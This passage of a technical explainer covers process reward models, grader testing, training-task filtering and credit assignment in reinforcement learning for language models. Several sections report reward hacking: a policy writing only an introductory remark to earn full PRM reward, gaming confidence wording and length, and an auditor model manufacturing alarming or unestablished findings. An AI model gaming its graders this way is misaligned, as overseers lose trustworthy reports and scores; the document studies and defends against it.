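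The gains were large on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The average F1 rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 with the filtered ones, and to 57.4 after relabelling. In one solution, the policy treated 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on the original labels gave that step 88.9 out of 100, and the final PRM gave it 35.8.

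Xie and colleagues justify letting the PRM overrule the labels by arguing that few errors remain after filtering. This is doubtful, since roughly three in ten filtered labels disagreed with the human ones in their own comparison. The benchmark results suggest that many errors were scattered enough that the PRM did not learn them. But if the PRM has learned a mistake from the labels, its score will match the wrong label, which will go uncorrected. Xie and colleagues also did not test whether the improved PRM helps in reinforcement learning.

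### AI judges and proof checkers

An AI judge can label a step by reading it, without continuations or a reference answer, but some judges are too lenient. In Xie and colleagues' comparison on olympiad problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct recognised 92.6% of the sound solutions as sound, but found the first mistake in only 38.7% of the flawed ones. GPT-4o found it in 45.8%, but wrongly faulted many more sound solutions. A grader trained on such labels is likely to reproduce the judge's biases.

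One remedy is *consensus filtering*, which keeps sampled labels only where a strong language model agrees with them. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on labels filtered this way, and its average F1 of 73.5 was the highest in the comparison. The filter may not fully explain that result, because the model had about 1.5 million training samples, while Xie and colleagues' had 128,000. Agreement also tends to be easiest to reach on easy steps, so the filter may discard labels for some of the most informative steps.

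When a program can check the reasoning, a developer doesn't have to rely on another model to label it. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that software can verify step by step, and uses them to train a grader that reads proofs in ordinary language. These labels are more objective than an AI judge's, but the method only works for reasoning that a person or program can express in Lean.

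### Labels from a model's own probabilities

Sampling takes a lot of compute because the completer has to write out every continuation. Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, instead measure how a step changes the probability that a model gives to the right answer. The answer is already in the text, so the model can compute its probability in a single pass without writing anything.

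Write $q$ for the question, $s_i$ for the step, $A$ for the right answer and $\tilde A_1,\dots,\tilde A_M$ for some plausible wrong answers. The label is

$$r_i=\log\frac{p(A\mid q,s_i)}{p(A\mid q)}-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde A_m\mid q,s_i)}{p(\tilde A_m\mid q)}$$

The first term measures how much the step raises the probability of the right answer, and the second measures how much it raises the probability of the wrong answers on average. Suppose reading "96 − 70 = 26, so 26 rolls are left" raises a model's probability for the right answer, 13, from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers its probability for the wrong answer 12 from 0.1 to 0.05. If 12 is the only wrong answer, the label is $\log 3-\log 0.5\approx1.79$. The remark about 8 × 12 would leave both probabilities about the same, so its label would be close to zero.

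Lee and colleagues used four wrong answers per problem and averaged over several wordings of the prompt. They then labelled the same 80,000 solutions with several methods and trained a PRM on each set of labels. The table shows how much compute each method used, relative to sampling eight continuations per step, and the average F1 of the resulting PRM on ProcessBench.

| Source of the labels | Time | Tokens generated | F1 |
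|---|---|---|---|
| Eight continuations per step | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27.7 |
| Continuations, plus the change in a second model's success rate | 1.17 | 2.38 | 36.6 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.16 | 0.02 | 34.6 |
| Continuations for the first step, answer probabilities afterwards | 0.30 | 0.18 | 36.8 |
| Continuations for the first step, random numbers afterwards | – | – | 18.7 |

The new labels took 84% less time and 98% fewer tokens to produce than sampled labels, and they produced a better PRM. The mixed version helps because the probabilities are noisy early in a solution, when the model is still far from an answer. The last row is a control, which shows that the gain did not come from the sampled first step alone.

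The wrong answers were essential. When the researchers used only the first term, the PRM ranked correct steps above incorrect ones less often than chance.

This method still needs a reference answer, and it measures how much a step changes a model's expectations, not whether the step is sound. A line that just stated "the answer is 13" might score very well, while a necessary step might score poorly if the model could already guess the answer from the question. Lee and colleagues tested their PRMs only as judges of finished solutions, so they did not find out whether a policy would exploit these weaknesses during training.

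Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, do without the reference answer too. Their method tries out every possible position for the first mistake. For each position $j$, a program inserts a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after step $j$, and a language model gives the probability of each sign. The score is

$$S(j)=\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^{+}+\log p_j^{-}$$

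and if the solution has no mistake, every step gets a plus sign.

Bakery rollout C is sound until 26 ÷ 2 = 12, its fifth step. If the language model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.9 after each of the first four steps, and a minus sign a probability of 0.8 after the fifth, then placing the mistake at step 5 scores $4\log0.9+\log0.8\approx-0.64$. Marking every step correct scores about −2.03, and placing the mistake at step 2 scores about −2.41, so step 5 is the most plausible choice.

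The researchers scored several solutions together, because a language model tends to judge better when it can compare examples. However, the joint score could become very high when every solution's mistake was marked at the same position, whether or not the marks were correct, so they had to add a correction. They then used reinforcement learning to train a PRM to choose high-scoring positions. This took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary training on human labels.

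The PRM was up to 15 percentage points more accurate at finding the first mistake than the same language model judging one solution at a time. When the PRM supplied the reward in reinforcement learning, reward hacking still occurred, but it was less frequent and less severe than with a PRM trained on human labels.

"Unsupervised" needs some qualification. Gadetsky and colleagues took the solutions from PRM800K and ignored its human labels, but OpenAI had already used answer checks and a PRM trained on such labels to choose many of those solutions. The training signal also comes from a language model's own judgment, so it can't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently.

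### What a training task needs

A task for reinforcement learning needs a result that a grader can check, and it has to be the right difficulty for the policy. As the first section showed, GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all get the same reward. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and the reward is simply 1 or 0, the chance that a group of $G$ rollouts contains both successes and failures is

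$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

With eight rollouts, this probability is 99% for a problem the policy solves half the time, 34% for one it solves 5% of the time, and 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. The figures are the same for problems it *fails* 5% or 1% of the time, so very hard and very easy problems mostly waste computation.

The right difficulty also changes during training. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, reliably solved about 10% of its competitive programming problems at the start of training and about 70% by the end. By then, the model could learn little from many of the problems that had once been useful.

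Reflection, the company that built Beam, collected several million tasks and kept nearly a million. It judged a task's difficulty by how often a particular model succeeded at it, and discarded tasks where all or nearly all attempts got the same reward. Every attempt may fail because the problem is hard, or because the answer key is wrong, a figure is missing or a website won't load. If every attempt succeeds, the question may give away the answer. Reflection used AI judges to investigate tasks where every attempt failed, and continued to remove tasks as it found faults during training.

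To help remove maths and science questions with wrong answer keys, Reflection dropped any question on which a strong model did worse than a weak one. If the key to the bakery problem wrongly gave 14, a strong model would keep answering 13 and be marked wrong every time, while a weak one might sometimes answer 14 by mistake. The rule misses a wrong key if both models always fail, and it can discard a good question by chance if each model makes only a few attempts. Reflection therefore also had models work out the answers again, and in some cases accepted a question only if several independent solutions agreed.

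Reflection warns that questions with guessable answers can teach a model to guess in its reasoning instead of working the answer out. It removed yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, questions with only a few possible results (such as the rank of a small matrix), and questions whose answers were unusually common in the whole collection (such as 0, 1 or π). It also treated a task as less suitable if the model could solve it without writing any reasoning, since rewarding the answer would then do little to encourage useful reasoning.

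Sometimes the question was sound but the grading was inconsistent. If the correct answer is listed as 3.5 m/s, an AI judge might accept 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s on one attempt and reject it on the next. A physics answer can also depend on whether the model takes gravity as 9.8 or 9.81 m/s². Either way, the same correct reasoning may earn a reward one time and a penalty the next. Reflection rewrote such questions to state the units, the precision and any constants.

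Programming tasks need a reliable test instead of a reliable answer. For changes to existing software, Reflection required the test to fail on the original code and pass on the reference solution. For tasks in a computer terminal, the reference solution had to earn full marks in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. An AI agent with a list of known tricks then tried to get full marks without doing the work, and Reflection threw out every task where the agent succeeded.

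Other AI judges looked for tests that were unfair to honest solutions. One compared each test with the instructions and, where it could, wrote an alternative program that followed the instructions but failed the test. These checks can remove known faults, but a policy may still find a new trick over millions of attempts. Reflection therefore had another judge look for cheating in software submissions that passed during training, and gave zero reward to any it caught.

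This filtering also narrows what the model can learn. Reflection excluded maths and science questions that required a proof, a written explanation or several separate answers, because its graders could not check them reliably. It kept some questions from online science forums by changing what they asked. For example, "derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk" became a request for the moment of inertia of a disk with mass $M$ and radius $R$. A program can easily grade the new version, but a model can earn the reward by remembering $\tfrac{1}{2}MR^2$ without deriving it. Reflection's filter for questions answerable from a memorised formula would have to remove this one too.

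## Building and testing the grader

Labels cover only the solutions that someone has examined, so a grader has to extend those judgments to new reasoning, often to millions of traces. Most graders start as ordinary language models, and the designs differ in what the developer trains them to produce. The design limits how much anyone can later learn about why a trace scored well.

### Classifying each step

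A PRM is usually a language model with a new kind of output. Gadetsky and colleagues describe a typical construction, in which the developer inserts a special marker after every step and passes the model's internal values at each marker through a small added network, which gives the probability that the step is correct. One pass over a solution scores all of its steps.

Write $q_t$ for that probability and $y_t$ for the label, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. Training lowers the *cross-entropy loss*, averaged over the $n$ labelled steps:

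$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\left[y_t\log q_t+(1-y_t)\log(1-q_t)\right]$$

The first four steps of bakery rollout C are correct, but the fifth, 26 ÷ 2 = 12, is wrong. If the PRM gives the first four steps a probability of 0.9 each and the fifth 0.2, the loss is about 0.13. If it gives the fifth step 0.9 as well, the loss rises to about 0.54. The loss grows without limit as the PRM becomes more confident in a wrong prediction.

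A developer can instead train the PRM to locate the first mistake. The log-likelihood of a first mistake at step $j$ has the same form as the score $S(j)$ in the previous section:

$$\log p(j)=\sum_{t<j}\log q_t+\log(1-q_j)$$

Here, though, a label supplies $j$ and training adjusts the probabilities.

For one solution labelled up to its first mistake, the two methods give the same total loss. They differ when later steps also have labels, because the first-error method ignores those labels. Gadetsky and colleagues prefer this method because it is unclear what "correct" means after a mistake.

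Neither method has a natural way to handle a model that makes a mistake and then fixes it, as reasoning models often do. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, address this with two probabilities for each step. The *break* probability $\alpha_t$ is the chance that the step spoils reasoning that was valid, and the *repair* probability $\beta_t$ is the chance that it fixes reasoning that was not. The probability $g_t$ that the reasoning is valid after step $t$ is then

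$$g_t=g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t)+(1-g_{t-1})\beta_t$$

Suppose the bakery reasoning has a 95% chance of being valid before the model writes 96 − 70 = 36. If that step has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0, the chance falls to 19%. If the next step corrects the subtraction, with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, the chance rises to about 91%. The final probability depends on every earlier one, so right-or-wrong labels on final answers can also help train the step scores. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and, for each solution with step labels, added three with only an outcome label.

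All these graders report where a solution went wrong, but not why they think so. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a PRM that also reports how far to trust its own score. It gives a mean $\mu_t$ and a concentration $\kappa_t$, which together determine a spread:

$$\sigma_t=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{\kappa_t+1}}$$

The adjusted score is $\mu_t-0.5\,\sigma_t$. A step with a mean of 0.8 gets 0.70 if the concentration is 3 and 0.78 if it is 99. The adjustment lowers high scores more when they are less certain, but the PRM's output still includes no explanation of the scores.

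### Writing a critique first

A *generative* PRM writes an assessment of the step before it scores it. Zheng and colleagues give a loss with two parts. For a reference critique $z^*_t$, written by a person or a stronger model, it is

$$L=-\log p(z^*_t\mid x,s_{1:t})+\lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(r_t,y_t)$$

where $x$ is the question, $s_{1:t}$ are the steps so far, $r_t$ is the score and BCE is the cross-entropy for one step. The first part teaches the model to write critiques like the reference, the second teaches it to reach the right verdict, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The score is often just the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no" after its critique.

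Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, built a grader that makes four checks on each step:

- Does it agree with the earlier steps?
- Do the later steps make reasonable use of it?
- Does it still serve the original question?
- Are its logic and arithmetic sound?

The grader sees the whole solution, along with its own verdicts on the earlier steps. The later steps matter because they may show that an odd detour was useful. The grader marked the wrong step as faulty in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. However, it can't judge a step properly until the solution is finished, so a developer who wants to score unfinished solutions has to complete them first.

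The researchers inserted errors into correct solutions and had a stronger model write the analyses that the grader learned to imitate. They then used GRPO to train the grader further on hard examples from PRM800K.

A person can quickly check a critique such as "26 ÷ 2 is 13, not 12." But the critique is also a reasoning trace written by another model, and the reason given may not be what produced the verdict. The second stage of GPRM's training used an outcome-based reward, which can reinforce a poor argument that ends in the right verdict, just like rollout B. A developer can test the reason given by correcting the fault described in the critique and grading the step again. If the score doesn't change, the critique probably left out what affected it.

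### Learning step scores from final answers

An *implicit* PRM needs no step labels at all. Yuan, Li and colleagues introduced the idea in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). They start with two copies of a language model, train one and keep the other fixed as a reference. Apart from a scaling constant, the score of each token is

$$r_t=\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

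where $\pi_\phi$ is the copy in training. The score is positive if that copy finds the token more likely than the reference does. The probability of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, so the token scores add up to a total $R$ for the solution. Training treats $1/(1+e^{-R})$ as the predicted chance that the final answer is right and applies the cross-entropy loss to that prediction.

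Suppose the token scores in the five steps of rollout A add up to 0.4, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. The total is 3.0, which gives a predicted 95% chance that the answer is right. Five steps scoring 0.6 each would give the same total and the same loss, so the label for one rollout isn't enough to determine which split is better. The PRM has to learn that from many rollouts, in which some kinds of step appear more often before wrong answers.

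This seems to work reasonably well. Yuan and colleagues found that adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement. But the score is hard to use as an explanation. It gives a number for every token, which is finer detail than the other graders provide, but the number only measures how much more probable the token is under one copy of a model than under another.

Outcome labels are cheap enough to collect throughout training, which is the basis of PRIME, a method that Cui, Yuan and colleagues present in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, sets out the cycle:

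1. The policy makes several attempts at each problem, and a program checks the answers.
2. The implicit PRM trains on those attempts, using only the right-or-wrong results.
3. The policy's advantage combines the PRM's token scores with the outcome reward, using the policy's other attempts as the baseline.

A process reward model (PRM) that is trained once and then frozen has no training data on habits the policy develops later. PRIME keeps training its grader on the policy's latest outputs, so the grader can learn to give lower scores to a new habit that leads to wrong answers. It gets no such evidence against a bad habit that appears alongside right answers.

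### Testing the grader on known mistakes

Before using a grader in training, a developer can give it solutions in which people have already found the mistakes. ProcessBench, the test from the previous section, draws on problems ranging from school maths to olympiads. If a grader finds the first mistake in a share $a$ of the flawed solutions and passes a share $b$ of the sound ones, its score is

$$F_1=\frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

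This measure exposes graders that approve everything. Such a grader has $a=0$ and $b=100\%$, which averages 50% but gives an F1 of zero.

The test's difficulty depends on which models wrote the solutions. *OPV* (2025) reports that most models with long reasoning score above 90 F1 at detecting whether a ProcessBench solution contains an error, though many still have difficulty locating it. The solutions came from older models that did not reason at length, and their mistakes tend to be elementary.

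Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) therefore built a harder test, *Hard2Verify*. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Annotators with advanced training in maths spent over 500 hours judging the 1,860 steps in these solutions. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, so a grader can't do well just by checking the final answer. The table gives F1 scores for finding the first mistake.

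| Grader | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | – |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as judge | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| GPRM-14B | 75.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| o1-mini as judge | 87.9 | – |
| GPT-5 as judge | – | 69.7 |

Llama's average accuracy on Hard2Verify was 49% and its F1 was 2.5, which implies that it passed about 98% of the sound solutions and found the first mistake in about 1% of the flawed ones. A policy trained on such a grader would earn nearly full marks for almost any solution. The results date from October 2025, and newer models may be much better judges. But policies improve too, and their mistakes are likely to become harder to find.

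Simple agreement with human labels can mislead in the same way. In Hard2Verify, 58% of the steps are correct, so a grader that approves every step agrees with the annotators 58% of the time. Where quality is a matter of judgment, people also disagree with each other, so the rate at which they agree is a more realistic target for the grader than 100%.

Reflection used this target for the judge that compared Beam's conversational answers with those of other models. Five people compared each pair of answers, and Reflection used the average of the three closest ratings as the label. This makes the labels steadier but discards dissenting ratings. Reflection then tried many versions of the judge's instructions until the judge's ratings matched the labels better than people's ratings matched each other. The judge later predicted that Beam would beat the model GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and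 human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

To maintain that agreement, Reflection collected new human labels every two weeks on answers from the latest version of the model, because what people preferred changed as the model improved. At first people mainly favored answers that covered the whole question, but later focus mattered more.

A third test changes the wording and checks whether the score stays the same. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) rephrased, lengthened, shortened and reordered solutions without changing the maths. These edits moved the average scores of two PRMs by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

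The researchers then made changes that should have lowered the score. When they altered the numbers in the question but kept the old solution, the average score fell by 0.85 with Qwen's PRM and by 0.45 with Skywork's. Adding an unfounded assumption to the reasoning lowered the average by 0.78 with Qwen's PRM but only 0.15 with Skywork's. Removing the question lowered Qwen's average by just 0.07, even though nobody can judge whether a solution is right without seeing the question. A grader's scores can therefore be very stable because something important has little effect on them.

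If the judge is a language model, the developer should also reword its instructions and regrade, because a verdict that depends on their phrasing is a poor basis for a reward. The developer can also check whether reasoning that the judge should not have seen affected its score, by changing only that reasoning and regrading.

### Why an accurate grader can still fail in training

A benchmark measures how well a grader does on a fixed set of solutions, but training changes the solutions the model produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review from a statistical perspective, notes that a grader that predicts well on the distribution of responses it was trained on may not predict well on responses from a policy that has learned to score highly.

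If a grader overrated one solution in a thousand, always because of the same odd habit, the error would hardly affect its benchmark score. But a batch of 1,000 problems with 64 rollouts each would contain about 64 solutions with that habit. Most of them would get a positive advantage, so training would make the habit more common.

Tiwari and colleagues watched this happen. They trained a small policy on problems from the 2024 AIME, using GRPO with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the smaller of Skywork's two PRMs, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To find out what had earned the extra reward, they had another model rephrase the trained policy's solutions to new problems and scored them again:

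| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, so that part came from style. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it didn't come from right answers either. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores from Skywork's larger PRM. The two tests used different sizes of the grader, but the contrast suggests that training can find unusual styles that a random sample of rewordings would miss.

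Qwen's PRM did worse, even though it scores far higher on ProcessBench than Skywork's larger model. It had also withstood a direct attack, in which an optimiser searched for short strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. In training, its reward reached the maximum within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had stopped doing maths and wrote only an introductory remark. This PRM looks for the first mistake, and the reward for a whole solution was its lowest step score. An introductory remark that makes no claims contains no mistakes, so it earned the full reward.

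This was a severe test because the policy had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of the problems, so there was little good reasoning to reward. There was also no check on the answer to correct for the PRM's errors. The test shows how a grader can fail, but it doesn't measure how often graders fail in well-designed systems.

A grader's accuracy at finding mistakes can be a poor guide to its usefulness, even when it is used only to choose between answers and not to train a model. Gadetsky and colleagues had several PRMs choose the best of eight answers to each problem in three maths test sets. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 31.5 on ProcessBench, which tests how well graders find mistakes, and the answers it chose had an average accuracy of 60.4%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, but the answers it chose had an average accuracy of 60.6%.

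Their reinforcement learning results also support this. Their unsupervised PRM averages about 48 on ProcessBench, well below the best PRMs of its time, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with it to the end of the run without signs of reward hacking. With a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions, training collapsed in under 50 iterations.

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that developers should judge PRMs by how they affect the policy. To do this, a developer can do a short trial run before the main one and track a reliable measure of success that isn't part of the reward. If the reward rises but the independent measure doesn't, the developer has found a fault that a fixed benchmark could have missed.

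### A rubric judge, from criteria to reward

Reports, spreadsheets and presentations often have no answer key to provide that independent measure. Reflection trained Beam on such work, so it had to build its checks into the grading.

The first step was to divide each task into *atomic* criteria, each covering one fact, calculation or requirement that a judge could verify separately. Reflection weighted the criteria by how much they would matter in the job and added penalties for undesirable content. The judge could open the files, redo the calculations and consult the sources. It scored each criterion, and the reward was 1 if the weighted total reached a threshold and 0 otherwise.

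For the bakery's letter to the customer with stale rolls, the rubric might award 5 points for the right refund, 3 for a true explanation, 1 for an apology and 1 for a polite tone, and deduct 4 for a promise the bakery can't keep. The threshold is 8.

| Letter | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right refund and true explanation, but curt | 8 | 1 |
| Right refund, apology and polite tone, but no explanation | 7 | 0 |
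| Everything asked for, plus a promise it can't keep | 6 | 0 |

Once a letter reaches the threshold, extra polish doesn't increase the reward, which removes one reason to impress the judge. But when a letter's score is near the threshold, misjudging one criterion changes the entire reward.

A judge's errors matter even more if a response has to meet every criterion to pass. Reflection used this rule for prompts that gave many instructions at once, with an average of about 22 criteria each, and found that it worked better than partial credit. If a judge were right about each criterion 98% of the time, and its errors were independent, a response that met all 22 criteria would still fail about 36% of the time.

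Reflection then used AI attackers to look for flaws in the professional tasks before training on them. Some attackers saw the rubric and grading instructions and looked for ways to earn points without doing the job. Others saw only what the policy would see and were better suited to finding faults in the task itself, such as ambiguities, missing information and unintended shortcuts.

Two judges assessed each piece of work from these attacks. One applied the rubric, and the other asked whether the work achieved its real purpose. If a letter satisfied the rubric but would leave the customer without a refund, the rubric could be exploited. If a good letter failed, the rubric was probably too narrow or the task poorly specified. This comparison is useful only if the two judges don't make the same mistakes. Reflection addressed a similar risk when AI models wrote new tasks. The same family of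 models wrote and first judged the tasks, so Reflection had a different family vote on the results, and only about 42% of the tasks survived.

During training, an *integrity judge* checked the finished work and the actions that led to it for shortcuts. It gave zero reward if the policy earned or tried to earn points by citing sources that didn't support its claims, meeting criteria only superficially, or influencing the evaluator. Reflection also reviewed rollouts afterward for new tricks, updated the judge, and withdrew affected tasks until it had repaired them. A shortcut the judge misses still earns full reward, so the later reviews matter as much as the judge.

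### When wording becomes the target

One of Beam's rewards failed because it favored a quality that the policy could imitate. Reflection wanted the model to answer factual questions when it knew the answer and decline when it didn't. It first ranked answers at five levels, from best to worst: confident and correct, hedged and correct, declined, hedged and wrong, and confidently wrong. The judge had to infer confidence from the wording, which a model can change without knowing anything more, and the policy learned to exploit this.

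The replacement gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $p$ on average, so it scores better than declining only when $p$ is above 0.5, however confident the answer sounds. Reflection also told the judge to penalise multiple answers and to treat hedged answers as declining.

The new reward mostly affected whether the model answered or declined a question, and had less effect on its knowledge. Before this training, when the model reasoned for longer, it gave wrong answers to 41% of the test questions it had declined after brief reasoning. Afterwards, the figure was 12%.

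A grader can also avoid absolute scores by comparing two responses. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a test of this in October 2026. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to question other AI models and uncover unwanted behaviour. Their first two rewards were *pointwise*, meaning that they scored one investigation at a time:

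- One measured how concerning the findings were, using ordinary production models as targets.
- The other was simply 1 or 0, with targets that had a hidden behaviour planted in their instructions.

The auditor exploited both. It learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions that it hadn't established.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This *pairwise* reward held up better, but they also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. In the best version, these targets made up half of the training.

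| Measure | Trained Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit quality | 72.7 | 68.0 |
| Realism | 14.0 (4.6 before training) | 13.1 |

The trained auditor also scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. On the combined measure, it matched Opus 4.6, a larger Claude model. Realism improved even though the reward did not include it, which is some evidence that the auditor had learned more than how to get high scores from the judge. The concern score and the pairwise reward used different targets, so the 1-or-0 reward gives the fairer comparison.

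Reflection also found that comparing answers worked better than scoring them one at a time when it trained Beam to be helpful in conversation. Scores for single answers fell within about a quarter of the available range, so they barely separated good answers from mediocre ones. The judge instead compared each answer with a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. Judges can favour whichever answer comes first, so Reflection kept the order the same for every attempt at a prompt. Any such bias then shifted the scores of all the attempts together, and GRPO removed it by subtracting their average.

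The policy could still exploit comparisons. The judge preferred longer answers, so Reflection subtracted a penalty for length. The policy also learned from other training tasks to ask needless follow-up questions, so Reflection added two more graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content. It weighted each warning according to how often human labels confirmed it.

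## Spreading one grade over many steps

With an outcome reward, GRPO gives every token in a rollout equal credit or blame, whatever each step contributed. Researchers have tried several ways of shifting that credit or blame towards the steps that affected the result.

### Equal credit for unequal steps

Here are two more attempts at the bakery problem. Rollout E takes a detour and gets the right answer:

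1. 12 × 8 = 96, so the bakery makes 96 rolls.
2. Packing all of them would take 96 ÷ 2 = 48 bags.
3. 96 − 70 = 26, so 26 rolls are left.
4. 26 ÷ 2 = 13, so the rolls fill 13 bags.

Rollout F starts well and fails at the end:

1. 12 × 8 = 96, so the bakery makes 96 rolls.
2. 96 − 70 = 26, so 26 rolls are left.
3. 26 ÷ 2 = 12, so the rolls fill 12 bags.

E and F form a group of two with rewards of 1 and 0, so every token in E gets an advantage of +1 and every token in F gets −1. The update reinforces E's useless second line as strongly as the subtraction that follows it, and it penalises two correct lines in F. The two effects roughly cancel on the first line, which is the same in both.

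Failed rollouts often begin with correct steps. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,000 failed rollouts and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On average, the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. In the failed traces that Yang and colleagues studied, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

### When averaging corrects the mistakes

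Suppose the policy solves the bakery problem 60% of the time. It writes 96 in two-thirds of its attempts and then succeeds 90% of the time, and it always fails when it writes anything else. Over many rollouts, the average advantage of those with 96 is

$$\frac{0.9-0.6}{\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}\approx+0.61$$

and the average for the others is about −1.22. Training therefore makes 96 more likely, even though one in ten of the rollouts that contain it fails as F did.

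The detour in E also receives the correct update on average. If the policy succeeds equally often with and without the detour, every continuation from that point has the same average advantage. The updates to these continuations then cancel, so the detour becomes neither more nor less likely.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove a general version of this. For a reward of 1 or 0, they show that the expected GRPO update on a question follows the gradient of

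$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

where $p$ is the policy's success rate on that question. This function rises with $p$, so the average update makes success more likely, and the misplaced credit is noise around the right direction. The proof assumes that the group is large enough to give the true mean and standard deviation, and that the current policy wrote the rollouts.

Averaging out the noise can take many rollouts. Suppose a step changes the chance of success by $\delta$, and the overall chance is near one half. The difference reaches two standard errors after about $2/\delta^2$ rollouts with the step and as many without it. That is 22 of each for a step that changes the chance by 30 percentage points, but 5,000 of each for a step that changes it by two. A long trace has hundreds of steps, many with small effects, and the policy rarely generates the same long opening twice.

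Spreading one grade over many steps is a worse problem for agents. Zhang describes tasks with more than 100 turns and hundreds of thousands of tokens, where one wrong tool call at turn three causes dozens of correct later actions to receive the same penalty. His survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment up to the end of July 2026. Of the 56 that propose a core method, 21 deal with reasoning, 31 at least partly with agents, and four with groups of agents. The methods include process reward models, repeated sampling from the middle of a rollout, judgments made with hindsight, and Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors.

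### Restarting from each step

Sampled labels come from restarting a solution partway through and having a model finish it. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses such restarts during reinforcement learning to set the advantages directly.

At the end of each step, the current policy writes $K$ continuations. Their average reward estimates $p_t$, the chance of success after step $t$, and every token in the step gets the advantage $p_t-p_{t-1}$. The policy does not train on the continuations.

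Suppose restarts gave the following estimates for the two bakery rollouts, with a 60% chance of success at the start.

| Step | GRPO advantage | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: 12 × 8 = 96 | +1 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| E2: the detour | +1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| E3: 96 − 70 = 26 | +1 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| E4: 26 ÷ 2 = 13 | +1 | 1 | +0.05 |
| F1: 12 × 8 = 96 | −1 | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| F2: 96 − 70 = 26 | −1 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
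| F3: 26 ÷ 2 = 12 | −1 | 0 | −0.95 |

The multiplication now gets the same credit in both rollouts, the detour gets none, and all the blame falls on the wrong division.

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested this with nine continuations per reasoning step, using models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on problems from GSM8K and MATH. Their main baseline was PPO, which uses a second network, the value network, to predict the reward. VinePPO reached higher accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other baselines with both models on both datasets. The restarts made each training step take up to five times as long for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one. But VinePPO needed so many fewer training steps that it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the small model and two-thirds of the time with the large one.

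The researchers also examined why PPO did worse. They approximated the true value at each point by running 256 continuations from it, then compared both methods' estimates with the result. At most about 65% of the value network's predictions came within 0.05 of the true value, compared with 70% to 90% of the estimates from nine restarts. For most of training, the value network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Yet it scored well on the usual measure of fit, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. Its predictions also got worse later in the solution, perhaps because early steps resemble ones it was trained on.

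Nine restarts still give a rough estimate. When the true chance is one half, the standard error is about 0.17, far larger than the effect of most steps. But the estimates are too high as often as they are too low, so their errors average out across rollouts. Raising the number of restarts from one to three to nine improved accuracy and shortened total training time.

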